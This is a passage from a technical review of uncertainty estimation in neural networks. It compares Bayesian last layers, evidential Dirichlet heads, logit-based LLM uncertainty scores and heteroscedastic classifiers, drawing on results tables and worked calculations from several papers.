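where the sum runs over the training examples and p̃_k is the softmax of the exponents in the bound. Each new example adds to the sum, so the variance falls as data accumulate. A KL term on logits has no such sum, and it pulls the variance towards the same reference value however much data there is.

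The formula is the Laplace one with p̃_k in place of p(1 − p). For a network that fits its training set, p̃_k is close to 1 on examples of class k and close to 0 on the rest, so S_k mostly depends on the number of class k examples and their features. In the cat and dog example, each class's weight on the first feature would have a variance of about 1/51, or 0.02. A Laplace approximation with separate weights for the two classes would give 0.1.

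The inverse-Wishart prior on the noise variances adds a penalty of ½[m/σ² + (ν + N + 1) log σ²] for each class, where N is the number of classes and m and ν are settings. The penalty is lowest at σ² = m/(ν + N + 1), which is 1/12 for ten classes with the library's defaults of m = ν = 1. The bound favors a lower variance, and with 5,000 training images per class, as in CIFAR-10, the two balance at σ² of about 0.013. This value depends on the prior and the number of images, not on how many labels are wrong, so the constant noise term doesn't measure label noise.

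The variance can also depend heavily on s, the prior variance. The paper recommends 1, but the library's default is 2 divided by the number of features. For a last layer with 640 features, the default is about 0.003, which makes the variance about 320 times smaller in directions that the data never covered.

### What the methods achieve

Harrison and colleagues compared these methods on one kind of image network, averaging over three training runs. The unfamiliar images were SVHN's house numbers and images from whichever of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the network had not trained on. The columns for unfamiliar images give AUROCs, computed for the plain network and VBLL using the highest predictive probability as the score.

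| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10: ECE | House numbers | CIFAR-100 images | Trained on CIFAR-100: ECE | House numbers | CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.028 | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.107 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.010 | 0.965 | 0.898 | 0.210 | 0.834 | 0.811 |
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.030 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| VBLL | 0.022 | 0.969 | 0.900 | 0.040 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
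| Ensemble of networks | 0.011 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.041 | 0.812 | 0.814 |

All three last-layer methods improved detection of house numbers, by 0.014 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.035 to 0.050 on CIFAR-100. They barely improved detection of images from the other CIFAR dataset, which look much more like the training images. VBLL added only 5 per cent to the training time per batch.

Laplace had the best calibration on CIFAR-10 and the worst on CIFAR-100, where its ECE was twice the plain network's. But Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, who tuned the settings for each dataset, found it well calibrated on ImageNet. The prior variance may explain much of this difference.

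It is unclear how much of VBLL's improvement comes from its variance. When Harrison and colleagues trained only the VBLL layer on top of a finished network, the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images was 0.943, no better than the plain network's 0.946. The same procedure did help on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC reached 0.843. They also tried multiplying the KL term by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. According to the formula for S_k, the smallest multiplier should cut the variance in well-covered directions about a thousandfold. But the negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 0.160, 0.162, 0.168 and 0.160 respectively, so the variance seems to matter little for familiar images.

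A distribution over weights can also help through the mean logits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) puts distributions over all of a network's weights, not only the last layer's. The network was trained on 500 handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. Mutual information, which measures how much the sampled networks disagree, had an AUROC of 0.816. The largest average logit, which does not measure disagreement, reached 0.917, compared with 0.530 for the largest logit of an ordinary network. The average logit was not better on every set of unfamiliar images, but it was clearly better on all four when a pretrained network was trained on CIFAR-10.

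### Adding a variance head to SNGP

HetSNGP (Fortuin et al.) uses both kinds of variance. SNGP supplies a distribution for each logit based on distance from the training data, and a variance head adds noise that depends on the input and can be correlated between classes. The two variances add up, so most of the uncertainty should come from the last layer's weights when an input is far from the training data, and from the head when it is an ambiguous training image.

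The order of training separates the head's noise from the uncertainty in the last layer's weights. During training, the program adds the noise to the mean SNGP logits and ignores the weight uncertainty. It computes the weight covariance in the last epoch and uses it only at test time. Fortuin and colleagues report that in the other designs they tried, the two parts competed to account for the uncertainty, and the variance head tended to absorb as much of it as possible. As printed, their training algorithm minimises the average of the losses over the noise samples, which would shrink the head's noise towards zero. The code may instead average the predicted probabilities before taking the loss, as the group's earlier heteroscedastic classifiers did.

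On ImageNet, the combination kept most of the accuracy gain from the variance head but lost SNGP's better calibration:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on corrupted images | ECE on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.759 | 0.033 | 0.419 | 0.096 |
| Variance head (HET) | 0.771 | 0.033 | 0.424 | 0.111 |
| SNGP | 0.757 | 0.014 | 0.420 | 0.046 |
| HetSNGP | 0.769 | 0.033 | 0.428 | 0.085 |

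When trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k and tested on five other versions of ImageNet, HetSNGP was the most accurate method on all five, by 0.6 to 1 percentage points over the next best.

The evidence on detecting unfamiliar images is much weaker. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images, every method had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Harrison and colleagues measured 0.795 for a plain network on the same pair of datasets, so the two papers probably computed the score differently. HetSNGP's results therefore support using it to improve accuracy on shifted data more than using it to detect unfamiliar images.

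### The variance mostly counts training examples

Huang and Mayer (2026), in *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, applied last-layer Laplace with a diagonal approximation, which ignores correlations between weights, to a system that finds aircraft in satellite images and assigns them to ten classes. The variance of a class's weights had a correlation of −0.91 with the number of training examples in the class. Huang and Mayer had hoped the variance would show how varied the aircraft in a class were, because some classes contain both long and short versions of the same plane, but its correlation with the variety of sizes was weak (about 0.4) and not statistically significant.

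The Laplace formula predicts this. Every example in which a class is a plausible answer adds to the sum, so a class with few examples keeps a large variance. The agreement was even closer for the bias, a constant that the last layer adds to each logit. Its variance had a correlation of 0.997 with one divided by the number of examples. For ranking whole classes, the variance therefore adds little to a count of the training labels. It could add information for single inputs, because φ'Sφ also depends on which features the examples had.

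The count can reveal a problem that other measures miss. The rarest class was the ARJ21, a regional jet, and the detector never chose it. Mutual information for this class was low (0.084) because the sampled sets of weights consistently scored it below the others, but its bias variance was the highest of the ten classes. Huang and Mayer then showed the detector the 27 images containing this jet about ten times as often. Average precision for the class, a measure of detection quality, rose from 0 to 0.139 on the test images. Its bias variance fell by 12.5 per cent, while the variances of the other nine classes rose. However, the Laplace formula counts a repeated image as new evidence, so the drop in variance doesn't show that the model had learned anything new about the jet.

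### When a strange input has familiar features

The variance φ'Sφ depends on the input only through its features, so inputs with the same features get the same variance whatever S is. If the network gives a photograph of a teapot the features (1, 0), the classifier in the earlier example assigns it a cat probability of 0.896 and a variance of 0.1, as it would for a typical cat. Networks may well produce such features, because training only encourages them to keep the information that separates the training classes.

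*CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly on a regression problem with synthetic data. Its model adds a variance head's output to φ'Sφ and uses the total to set the width of prediction intervals, which should contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time. The paper compared familiar inputs with two kinds of shifted inputs, only one of which had a shift visible in the learned features.

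| Test inputs | Distance from training data, raw inputs | Distance, learned features | Share of variance from the weights | Intervals that contain the answer, head only | Intervals that contain the answer, head and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Shift visible in the features | 5.7 | 33.3 | 72% | 19% | 39% |
| Shift hidden by the features | 4.7 | 4.0 | 18% | 41% | 43% |

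When the shift was not visible in the features, the weights' share of the variance rose only from 5 to 18 per cent, and the intervals hardly improved. Even when it was visible, the intervals contained the answer only 39 per cent of the time, which is better than with the variance head alone but far below 90 per cent.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compared a distribution over the last layer's weights with one over all the weights, approximating the network as a linear function of the weights in each case. In experiments on regression, classification and language tasks, the last layer gave comparable uncertainty estimates with much less computation, even though earlier layers may still distinguish the teapot from a cat. In Wilson and colleagues' theoretical analysis of networks with random weights, using all the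 weights helped only when the training examples far outnumbered the units in a layer. They conclude that the uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

This result makes the extra computation for a full treatment hard to justify on ordinary benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out the teapot problem. Both versions start from the same trained network, so both may miss a difference that its early layers have already discarded. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) also finds that when several last layers share one frozen set of features, whether detection improves depends on the quality of those features. Spectral normalisation in SNGP is meant to prevent the problem by making the hidden layers keep different inputs apart.

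### Language models

A Bayesian last layer is attractive for language models because running the whole network repeatedly would take a lot of compute. Harrison and colleagues tested VBLL on film reviews, using features from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. With few training reviews, when uncertainty about the weights should matter most, VBLL had a clearly lower negative log-likelihood and ECE than an ordinary classifier on the same features.

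*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (Xiang, Li and Lu, 2026) combines VBLL with fine-tuning. LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune a language model with little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. Xiang and colleagues argue that this correction often acts in almost a single direction, which makes the features of different inputs too similar and the last-layer variance less informative. Their method forces the correction to use several independent directions. On two Llama models and six benchmarks, it had better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods, many of which must run the language model several times. The correction is only a small part of the weights, though, so a correction that acts in few directions doesn't by itself prove that the features have become too similar.

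*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* puts distributions over weights throughout a language model, not just in the last layer. Leaving out one quarter of the layers at a time showed that the earliest quarter mattered most for calibration. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) fit a Bayesian linear regression between each layer and the next, and combine the results into a single uncertainty score. They report consistent improvements over existing methods, including the highest softmax probability. Both results are hard to reconcile with Wilson and colleagues' finding that the last layer is enough, although the three papers put distributions on different weights and test different things.

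## Are Dirichlet heads more reliable?

The variance from a Bayesian last layer shrinks as training examples accumulate. A Dirichlet head is meant to give a similar signal in a single forward pass, without a distribution over weights. The distribution it outputs should be narrower where there is more evidence in the training data, but the usual training losses don't depend on the amount of evidence.

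### Same probabilities, different evidence

A Dirichlet distribution over three classes has three positive parameters, α₁, α₂ and α₃, with sum S. Its density at a probability vector p is proportional to p₁^(α₁−1) · p₂^(α₂−1) · p₃^(α₃−1), and the average probability of class k is α_k/S. For cat, dog and fox, the parameters (6, 3, 1) and (60, 30, 10) both give average probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the standard deviation of the cat probability is 0.148 for the first and 0.049 for the second.

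Dirichlet parameters work like counts. A Bayesian who starts from the uniform distribution, (1, 1, 1), adds one to a class's parameter for each label of that class. Five cats and two dogs lead to (6, 3, 1), while it takes 59 cats, 29 dogs and 9 foxes to reach (60, 30, 10). *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) uses this to sort three-class predictions into four cases, according to whether one class dominates or the classes balance, and whether there is much evidence or little. A softmax output can't show how much evidence there is.

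### How evidential deep learning trains the head

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) replaces the softmax with a ReLU, so that every output is zero or positive. It treats each output as the evidence e_k for a class and sets α_k = e_k + 1. With K classes and S the sum of the α_k, the belief in class k is e_k/S and the uncertainty mass is K/S. The beliefs and the uncertainty mass add up to one. For α = (6, 3, 1), the beliefs are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the uncertainty mass is 0.3. For α = (60, 30, 10), the uncertainty mass is 0.03, and with no evidence it is 1.

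The scheme comes from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with incomplete evidence. Subjective logic recovers probabilities by dividing the uncertainty mass among the classes (*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, 2024). With equal shares, cat gets 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is its average probability under the Dirichlet.

Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses. One is the log loss of the Dirichlet's mean, −log(α_y/S), where y is the labelled class and S is the sum of the α values. It is the same for α = (6, 3, 1) and α = (60, 30, 10) whatever the label, so minimizing it doesn't favour either one.

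A Dirichlet head can be trained on the average of the cross-entropy losses over the distributions it predicts. This average is exactly ψ(S) − ψ(α_y), where S is the sum of the parameters, α_y is the parameter for the correct class, and ψ is the digamma function (close to a logarithm for large inputs). If the label is cat, the loss is 0.546 for (6, 3, 1) and 0.514 for (60, 30, 10). The larger parameters also give a lower loss if the label is dog or fox. Training on this loss therefore pushes the evidence up on every example, just as it shrinks the variance of Gaussian logits.

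They chose the third, the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet, because the other two produced excessive beliefs and less stable results. It equals

Σ_k (t_k − p̄_k)² + Σ_k p̄_k(1 − p̄_k)/(S + 1),

where p̄_k is the average probability of class k, and t_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The second sum is the variance, and it too falls as evidence grows, from 0.049 for (6, 3, 1) to 0.005 for (60, 30, 10).

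### What the KL term does to the evidence

Sensoy and colleagues added a KL term to stop the network from collecting evidence for the wrong classes. They reset the labelled class's parameter to 1, so that evidence for the correct class doesn't add to the penalty, then penalise the divergence of the result from the uniform Dirichlet (1, 1, 1). If the label is cat, (6, 3, 1) becomes (1, 3, 1), with a penalty of 0.63, and (60, 30, 10) becomes (1, 30, 10), with a penalty of 3.33. The term's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network doesn't settle on the uniform distribution for examples it might still learn to classify.

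"Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty" uses a loss designed to shrink the total evidence to zero on any example that the network can't classify correctly. This makes ambiguous inputs look like inputs the network has little data on. Take two classes and a group of inputs that the network can't tell apart. If all the labels agree, the loss keeps falling as evidence for that class grows, so the uncertainty mass falls towards zero. If the labels split evenly, the loss is lowest when both Dirichlet parameters are about 1.12, which gives an uncertainty mass of 0.89. It stays at 0.89 even after a million labels, although the data then show very precisely that the probability is one half.

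In a test with a rotated handwritten 1, the evidential network behaved as users want. An ordinary network called the digit a 2 with high confidence at rotations between about 60 and 100 degrees, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

### Tying evidence to feature density

The loss doesn't control what the head outputs on inputs unlike the training data. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann tried to fix this in 2020 with Posterior Networks, which Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* In these networks, the evidence for a class is the number of its training examples multiplied by the density of that class's features at the input. A class with 5,000 training images and a density of 0.002 at some input gets evidence of 10. Far from the training features, the densities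 are close to zero, so the Dirichlet returns to (1, 1, 1).

If a network maps a teapot to the same features as a cat, the teapot still falls in a high-density region, so density models have the same weakness as a Bayesian last layer. Shen and colleagues also found that these models can perform poorly even with a moderate number of feature dimensions, and they saw no clear advantage over a plain Dirichlet head on image data.

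### Why the number of examples drops out

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) sets two requirements for a loss that trains such predictions, using the simplest case of repeated tosses of one coin. As tosses accumulate, the predicted uncertainty should, on average, never grow, and should fall at some point. With unlimited tosses, the prediction should converge to the coin's true probability of heads, with no spread left.

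Training a Dirichlet head by averaging a convex loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error, over its predicted distribution provably fails to make the distribution's spread measure uncertainty, because the loss is lowest when there is no spread, whatever the sample size. After three heads and one tail, for example, the best prediction is complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.75.

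A KL penalty towards the uniform distribution doesn't fix this, because training applies it to every example, like the KL term on Gaussian logits. Four coin flips with three heads give every possible prediction the same average loss as 4,000 flips with 3,000 heads, so the best prediction is the same in both cases. Bengs and colleagues point out that a researcher could lower the KL weight as the data grow, but then the researcher would be setting the uncertainty by hand.

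Shen and colleagues worked out exactly what the head learns. They took the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet plus λ times the KL divergence from the uniform Dirichlet, which is equivalent to the Posterior Networks loss. Suppose the true label probabilities at an input are p. Up to a constant, the loss there is λ times the KL divergence between the predicted distribution and a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + p_k/λ. That Dirichlet is therefore the best prediction. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 it gives:

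| λ | Best parameters | Uncertainty mass | Average probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6, 1.3, 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 7, 4, 2 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 61, 31, 11 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

The best parameters don't depend on the size of the training set. The total evidence is 1/λ at every familiar input, so researchers set it by choosing λ, just as they choose the reference variance in a KL term on Gaussian logits. Posterior Networks multiply the feature density by the class size, but this doesn't necessarily make the evidence grow with the data. The target stays fixed as the dataset grows, and the network can meet it by spreading its features out until their density falls in proportion. The KL term of Sensoy and colleagues doesn't penalize evidence for the labelled class, so its best parameters differ from these, but the even split above shows that they don't depend on the amount of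 data either.

The proofs by Bengs and colleagues for the KL-penalised loss contain errors, but correcting them doesn't vindicate the method. Shen and colleagues found that the proofs treat the entropy of a distribution with no spread as 0, when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, the claim that a small λ always gives complete certainty fails. The claim that uncertainty remains even with unlimited data becomes stronger, since it holds for every positive λ and not just for large ones.

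Their simulation doesn't illustrate the theorems either. With λ = 1 and a fair coin, the entropy of the best prediction fell from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, on a scale where 9.97 is uniform and 0 is certain. It was 4.87 both for 1,000 tosses with λ = 0.1 and for 100,000 tosses with λ = 10. We'd expect the results to depend only on the number of tosses divided by λ, as they do here, if the program counted the KL term once for the whole dataset. That is ordinary Bayesian inference, in which uncertainty does fall with more data.

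### Could a different loss work?

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could reward a model for reporting its actual uncertainty. Cross-entropy is such a loss for ordinary probabilities.

Suppose one forecaster's belief about a photograph is the Dirichlet (6, 3, 1) and another's is (60, 30, 10). Both think the label will be cat with probability 0.6, dog with 0.3 and fox with 0.1. They therefore expect the same loss from any distribution they might report, so no loss on a single label can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief. As with the X-rays, a second label for the same photograph would help, but only a little, because the forecasters give two cat labels probabilities of 0.382 and 0.362.

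The theorem in the paper is stated more strongly. Under either of two conditions, it also rules out losses for which the honest report only ties for best. One condition is that the loss is continuous and ranks predictions only by the average probability they give the observed label. As printed in January 2023, this part can't be right, because with two classes the squared error of the average probability meets the condition and an honest report minimises it. Every other distribution with the same average also minimises it, so this loss still gives no incentive to report the amount of evidence honestly.

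Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning this kind of uncertainty requires a Bayesian method with a prior. Shen and colleagues reply that the result only covers losses that compare a predicted distribution with a label. A head can instead learn to copy a distribution built in another way. They trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained one Dirichlet head to match the spread of their predictions. The head's epistemic uncertainty changed as it should with the amount of data. This approach requires training all the other networks first.

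### Is the uncertainty a mirage?

Shen and colleagues also tested their theory on real images. They trained evidential networks on more and more data and measured mutual information, the usual epistemic score for a Dirichlet. Test accuracy rose, but the score stayed almost constant. The aleatoric score, which should depend only on the data, changed with λ.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) uses a different standard, the spread of predictions from retraining an ordinary classifier on many fresh datasets of the same size. For any data source, the evidential prediction fails to match this spread for at least one λ.

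Dirichlet heads often detect unfamiliar inputs well. To explain this, Shen and colleagues compare them with energy-based detectors, which use the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits as a score. Some of these detectors train the network to make the score high on familiar inputs and low on unfamiliar ones. The logarithm of the total evidence S plays the same role in a Dirichlet head. With λ = 0.01 and three classes, S should be about 103 on familiar inputs. If the training includes unfamiliar images with a uniform target, S should be 3 on those. Without such images, whether S is low on unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network generalises.

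This reading also fits their results on CIFAR-10, where detection improved each time they lowered λ, from 0.1 to 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. A smaller λ trains the network to assign more evidence to familiar images, which leaves more room for unfamiliar images to score lower. The improvement doesn't come from a more accurate measure of the network's uncertainty.

### Reading the objective as an ordinary loss

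*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* accepts much of this criticism and drops the Bayesian interpretation of both the KL term and the averaged loss. Averaging over the Dirichlet gives a loss that is just a formula in the network's outputs. The paper proves that, for smooth losses, this formula differs from the ordinary loss at the average probabilities by an amount that shrinks like 1/S. For cross-entropy, the proof also needs the labelled class's probability to stay away from zero. In the cat example above, the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.511, and the gap is 0.035 for (6, 3, 1) and 0.003 for (60, 30, 10). The softmax classifier is the special case in which the Dirichlet parameters are the exponentials of the logits.

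The paper tests this on a 30-class dataset of spoken commands. The classifier withholds its most uncertain answers, scored by either the entropy of the average probabilities or the uncertainty mass, until 99.9 per cent of the remaining ones are correct. The table gives the share of all recordings that it then answers correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Accuracy, nothing withheld (%) | Entropy as score (%) | Uncertainty mass as score (%) |
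|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.2 | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax with KL term | 96.8 | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Evidential cross-entropy with KL term | 96.9 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Evidential cross-entropy, no KL term | 96.7 | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary loss at the evidential averages | 96.8 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

Without a KL term, the uncertainty mass predicts errors poorly, and averaging over the Dirichlet doesn't help. With the KL term, it predicts them about as well as entropy does. Entropy from a plain softmax predicted errors best, although the results at this strict threshold varied by several points between runs.

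The KL term probably improves the uncertainty mass by making it carry the same information as the confidence. If the penalty removes all evidence for the wrong classes, their parameters are all 1, and a single number, S, determines the whole Dirichlet. With 30 classes, the top probability is then 1 − (29/30)u, where u is the uncertainty mass, so a u of 0.1 always gives a top probability of 0.903. Entropy and uncertainty mass must then rank the recordings identically, and the two columns match for the evidential version with the KL term. They also match in the last row, although the paper lists no KL term for that version, so its training may have differed slightly from the description.

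The test used one dataset and only familiar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, the advice is the opposite. Shen and colleagues and *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* both argue that leaving out the KL term can improve detection of these inputs, as *Plug-in Losses* notes.

### Token logits as evidence

A language model picks each next token (a word or part of a word) with a softmax over its whole vocabulary. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that a low probability can mean two different things. A Llama 2 model gave its top choice a probability of only 0.377 when asked to name a US president, because many names would be correct. It was much more confident about the future of the universe, where it had learned only one hypothesis.

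One method uses the K largest logits as the Dirichlet parameters α_k, without retraining. The epistemic score is K divided by the sum of (α_k + 1), and the aleatoric score is the average entropy of distributions drawn from the Dirichlet. High aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty should mean that the model has learned several good answers.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits with the same softmax probabilities can have different epistemic scores. For example, (20, 18) and (30, 28) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but their epistemic scores are 0.050 and 0.033. They argue that cross-entropy splits into an evidential loss plus a remainder that constrains the size of the logits. The split is algebraically correct, but it adds and subtracts the same terms. The remainder therefore exactly cancels any effect that shifting all the logits equally has on the evidential loss, so the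 total doesn't constrain the shift. The gradients with respect to the logits also sum to zero on every example, so the loss never directly pushes their common level up or down.

The aleatoric score can also differ widely from the entropy of the model's own token probabilities. A Dirichlet with parameters (20, 18) has average probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47, while the model picks a token using probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The Dirichlet's average entropy is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options, but the entropy of the model's probabilities is 0.37.

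The argument about sample size applies here too. Ma and colleagues want to distinguish a question that appeared three times in training, with three different answers, from one that appeared 3,000 times with the same three answers equally often. In both cases, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability of one third. Any difference in the logits must come from the course of training, for example because three examples weren't enough to move them far.

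Even so, the score was useful in their tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they rated each response by its least reliable tokens. Across six Llama models, this rating separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80, which was 0.02 to 0.08 above the best alternative, the entropy of the token probabilities. They also let the models add a second label when classifying the emotions in tweets, but only if the epistemic score was low. This did better than rules based on probability or entropy for all six models.

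The size of the logits may therefore carry information about reliability that the softmax discards, much as the size of an image classifier's logits helps to detect unfamiliar images. The results don't show that the size measures how much evidence the model has. Two language models could agree on the probability of every token, and so write the same text, but have different epistemic scores.

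## Does modelling logit noise help with mislabelled and ambiguous data?

A logit variance that doesn't measure uncertainty can still be worth learning if the noise makes the classifier more accurate. The best evidence for this comes from heteroscedastic (HET) classifiers, whose logit noise depends on the input. On large image datasets with many wrong or debatable labels, they are usually more accurate than plain classifiers, but several experiments suggest that the noise mostly makes training more robust. Segmentation is different because one draw of noise can affect thousands of labels.

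### Picking the class with the highest noisy score

In the random utility interpretation, the label is the class with the highest noisy logit. With Gaussian noise, a program estimates each class's probability by drawing the logits many times and counting how often that class has the highest one. In the four draws for the cat photograph, cat has the highest logit twice and dog twice, so the estimated probabilities are 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for dog and zero for fox.

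A network can't learn from these counts because a tiny change to a logit almost never changes the winner, so the gradient is zero. *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* replaces each win with a softmax of the drawn logits divided by a temperature τ. For the fourth draw, with logits of 1, 1.5 and 0, the softmax gives dog 0.55 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1, which is close to the 1 that counting would record. A low temperature is therefore closer to the assumed process, but it makes the gradients vary more from draw to draw. The best τ was 0.9 on ImageNet and 0.15 on two larger datasets.

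### Letting similar classes share noise

HET also lets the noise on different classes be correlated. For each draw, the program generates one random number per class and R more that all the classes share. The noise on class c is that class's own number times a scale d_c, plus a weighted sum of the shared numbers. If V is the matrix of weights, the covariance matrix of the logits is VV' plus a diagonal matrix of the squared scales.

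Suppose one random number is shared across the classes' logits, with weight 1 for partridge, −1 for ruffed grouse and 0 for tennis ball. A positive draw raises the partridge logit and lowers the grouse logit, and a negative draw does the reverse. The model then treats either bird as a plausible label without becoming less certain about tennis ball. After training on ImageNet, these two birds had the most negative average covariance of any pair, at −0.46, followed by "projectile" and "missile". Some pairs of similar dog breeds had positive covariances, such as French bulldog and Boston terrier at 0.27.

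A Taylor expansion explains the signs. If the label is class k, each unit of covariance between k and a rival j changes the log-likelihood by about −p_j(1 − 2p_k), and each unit between two rivals i and j changes it by about 2p_i·p_j. Training therefore makes the noise on the two birds' logits move in opposite directions when the network favours the wrong bird, and makes the noise on two breeds' logits move together when both are rivals of the labelled class. Averaged over the labels, these effects cancel once the predicted probabilities match the label proportions, as the effects of the variances do.

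Both formulas are largest for classes to which the network gives high probabilities, so we'd expect the pairs to be sensible. A plain classifier's probabilities also show which classes it confuses, so the pairs aren't evidence that the covariances add information.

### Counting the parameters

The ResNet-152 network in these experiments has 2,048 features, so each extra output needs 2,049 parameters, including a constant. With 1,000 classes and R = 15, HET predicts 15,000 weights and 1,000 scales for each image, which adds 32.8 million parameters to a network of 60.2 million. Predicting a full covariance matrix would have added more than 1 billion parameters.

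ImageNet-21k has 21,843 classes, so with R = 50, predicting a separate matrix V for each image would take 2.2 billion weights. For datasets this large, HET uses the same V for all images, and the network predicts only a multiplier for each class. How strongly each class takes part in the shared noise can then vary between images, but which classes move together can vary only a little. This version still adds 90.6 million parameters to a plain network of 102.9 million.

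HET-XL, the method in *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers*, adds the noise to the features instead, and the last layer turns it into logit noise. If the features have noise covariance Σ and class c has last-layer weights w_c, its logit has variance w_c'Σw_c. This mirrors the Bayesian last layer, where the weights are uncertain and the features are fixed. Classes with similar weights get similar noise. The noise model has no parameters for individual classes, so the 8.5 million parameters HET-XL adds on ImageNet-21k would not increase with more classes.

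HET-XL can learn its temperature from the training data because a network trained on millions of images for only a few passes has little chance to overfit a single parameter. On ImageNet-21k, with seven passes through the data, the learned temperature gave a precision (the share of images whose top-scoring class is a correct label) of 0.435. A grid search gave 0.433, and a more elaborate search that took 30 full training runs gave 0.428.

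### Results on large image datasets

The 2021 experiments compared HET with a plain classifier and with a version whose noise is independent across classes. ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs. WebVision has the same 1,000 classes, but its 2.4 million photographs come from the web, with labels taken automatically from the surrounding text. Images in ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M, a private Google dataset, can have several labels. For these two, the table gives global average precision (called accuracy in the paper's abstract), which measures how well the classifier ranks correct labels above wrong ones. Each figure averages five runs.

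| Dataset and measure | Plain | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| WebVision, accuracy (%) | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet-21k, average precision (%) | 45.9 | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| JFT-300M, average precision (%) | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.7 |

Independent noise provides 2.0 of the 2.6 points gained on ImageNet, and the correlations provide the other 0.6. The temperature matters a great deal on the two larger datasets, where independent noise at τ = 1 (Kendall and Gal's model) had the same average precision as the plain classifier. On WebVision, HET beat the best earlier published result by 1.6 points, but the plain classifier also beat that result by 1.1, perhaps because it trained for longer.

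Extra parameters don't explain HET's ImageNet gain, since a plain network with as many parameters reached only 77.1 per cent. The choice of loss explains more of it. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have one label, and training a plain network on a separate yes-or-no question for each class raised its accuracy to 78.2 per cent without any logit noise. The same change barely affected HET, which stayed at about 79.3 per cent. The paper concludes that the noise model already accounts for whatever the yes-or-no training corrects, and argues for HET because its outputs are probabilities that sum to one. But HET adds only about 1 point over a plain network trained on yes-or-no questions.

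The HET-XL experiments used larger datasets, including JFT-4B with 4 billion images, and added a vision transformer. The table gives precision:

| Dataset | Network | Plain | HET | HET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT-300M | ResNet-152 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.467 |
| JFT-300M | Transformer | 0.468 | 0.484 | 0.498 |
| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-152 | 0.461 | 0.475 | 0.486 |
| ImageNet-21k | Transformer | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.474 |
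| JFT-4B | ResNet-152 | 0.508 | 0.512 | 0.517 |
| JFT-4B | Transformer | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.544 |

HET-XL had the highest precision in every row, though HET fell below the plain classifier in two. The JFT-4B gain is bigger than it looks, because the plain ResNet needed three passes over the 4 billion images to reach 0.518, while HET-XL reached 0.517 in one.

Some of the gain comes from the learned temperature alone. On JFT-300M, a learned temperature raised the plain ResNet's precision from 0.429 to 0.449, higher than HET with a tuned temperature. With learned temperatures, HET reached 0.461 and HET-XL 0.467, so the noise accounts for at most 0.018 of HET-XL's 0.038 gain in the table. On ImageNet-21k, a learned temperature didn't help the plain network, and HET-XL kept its whole lead.

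### Better uncertainty or more robust training?

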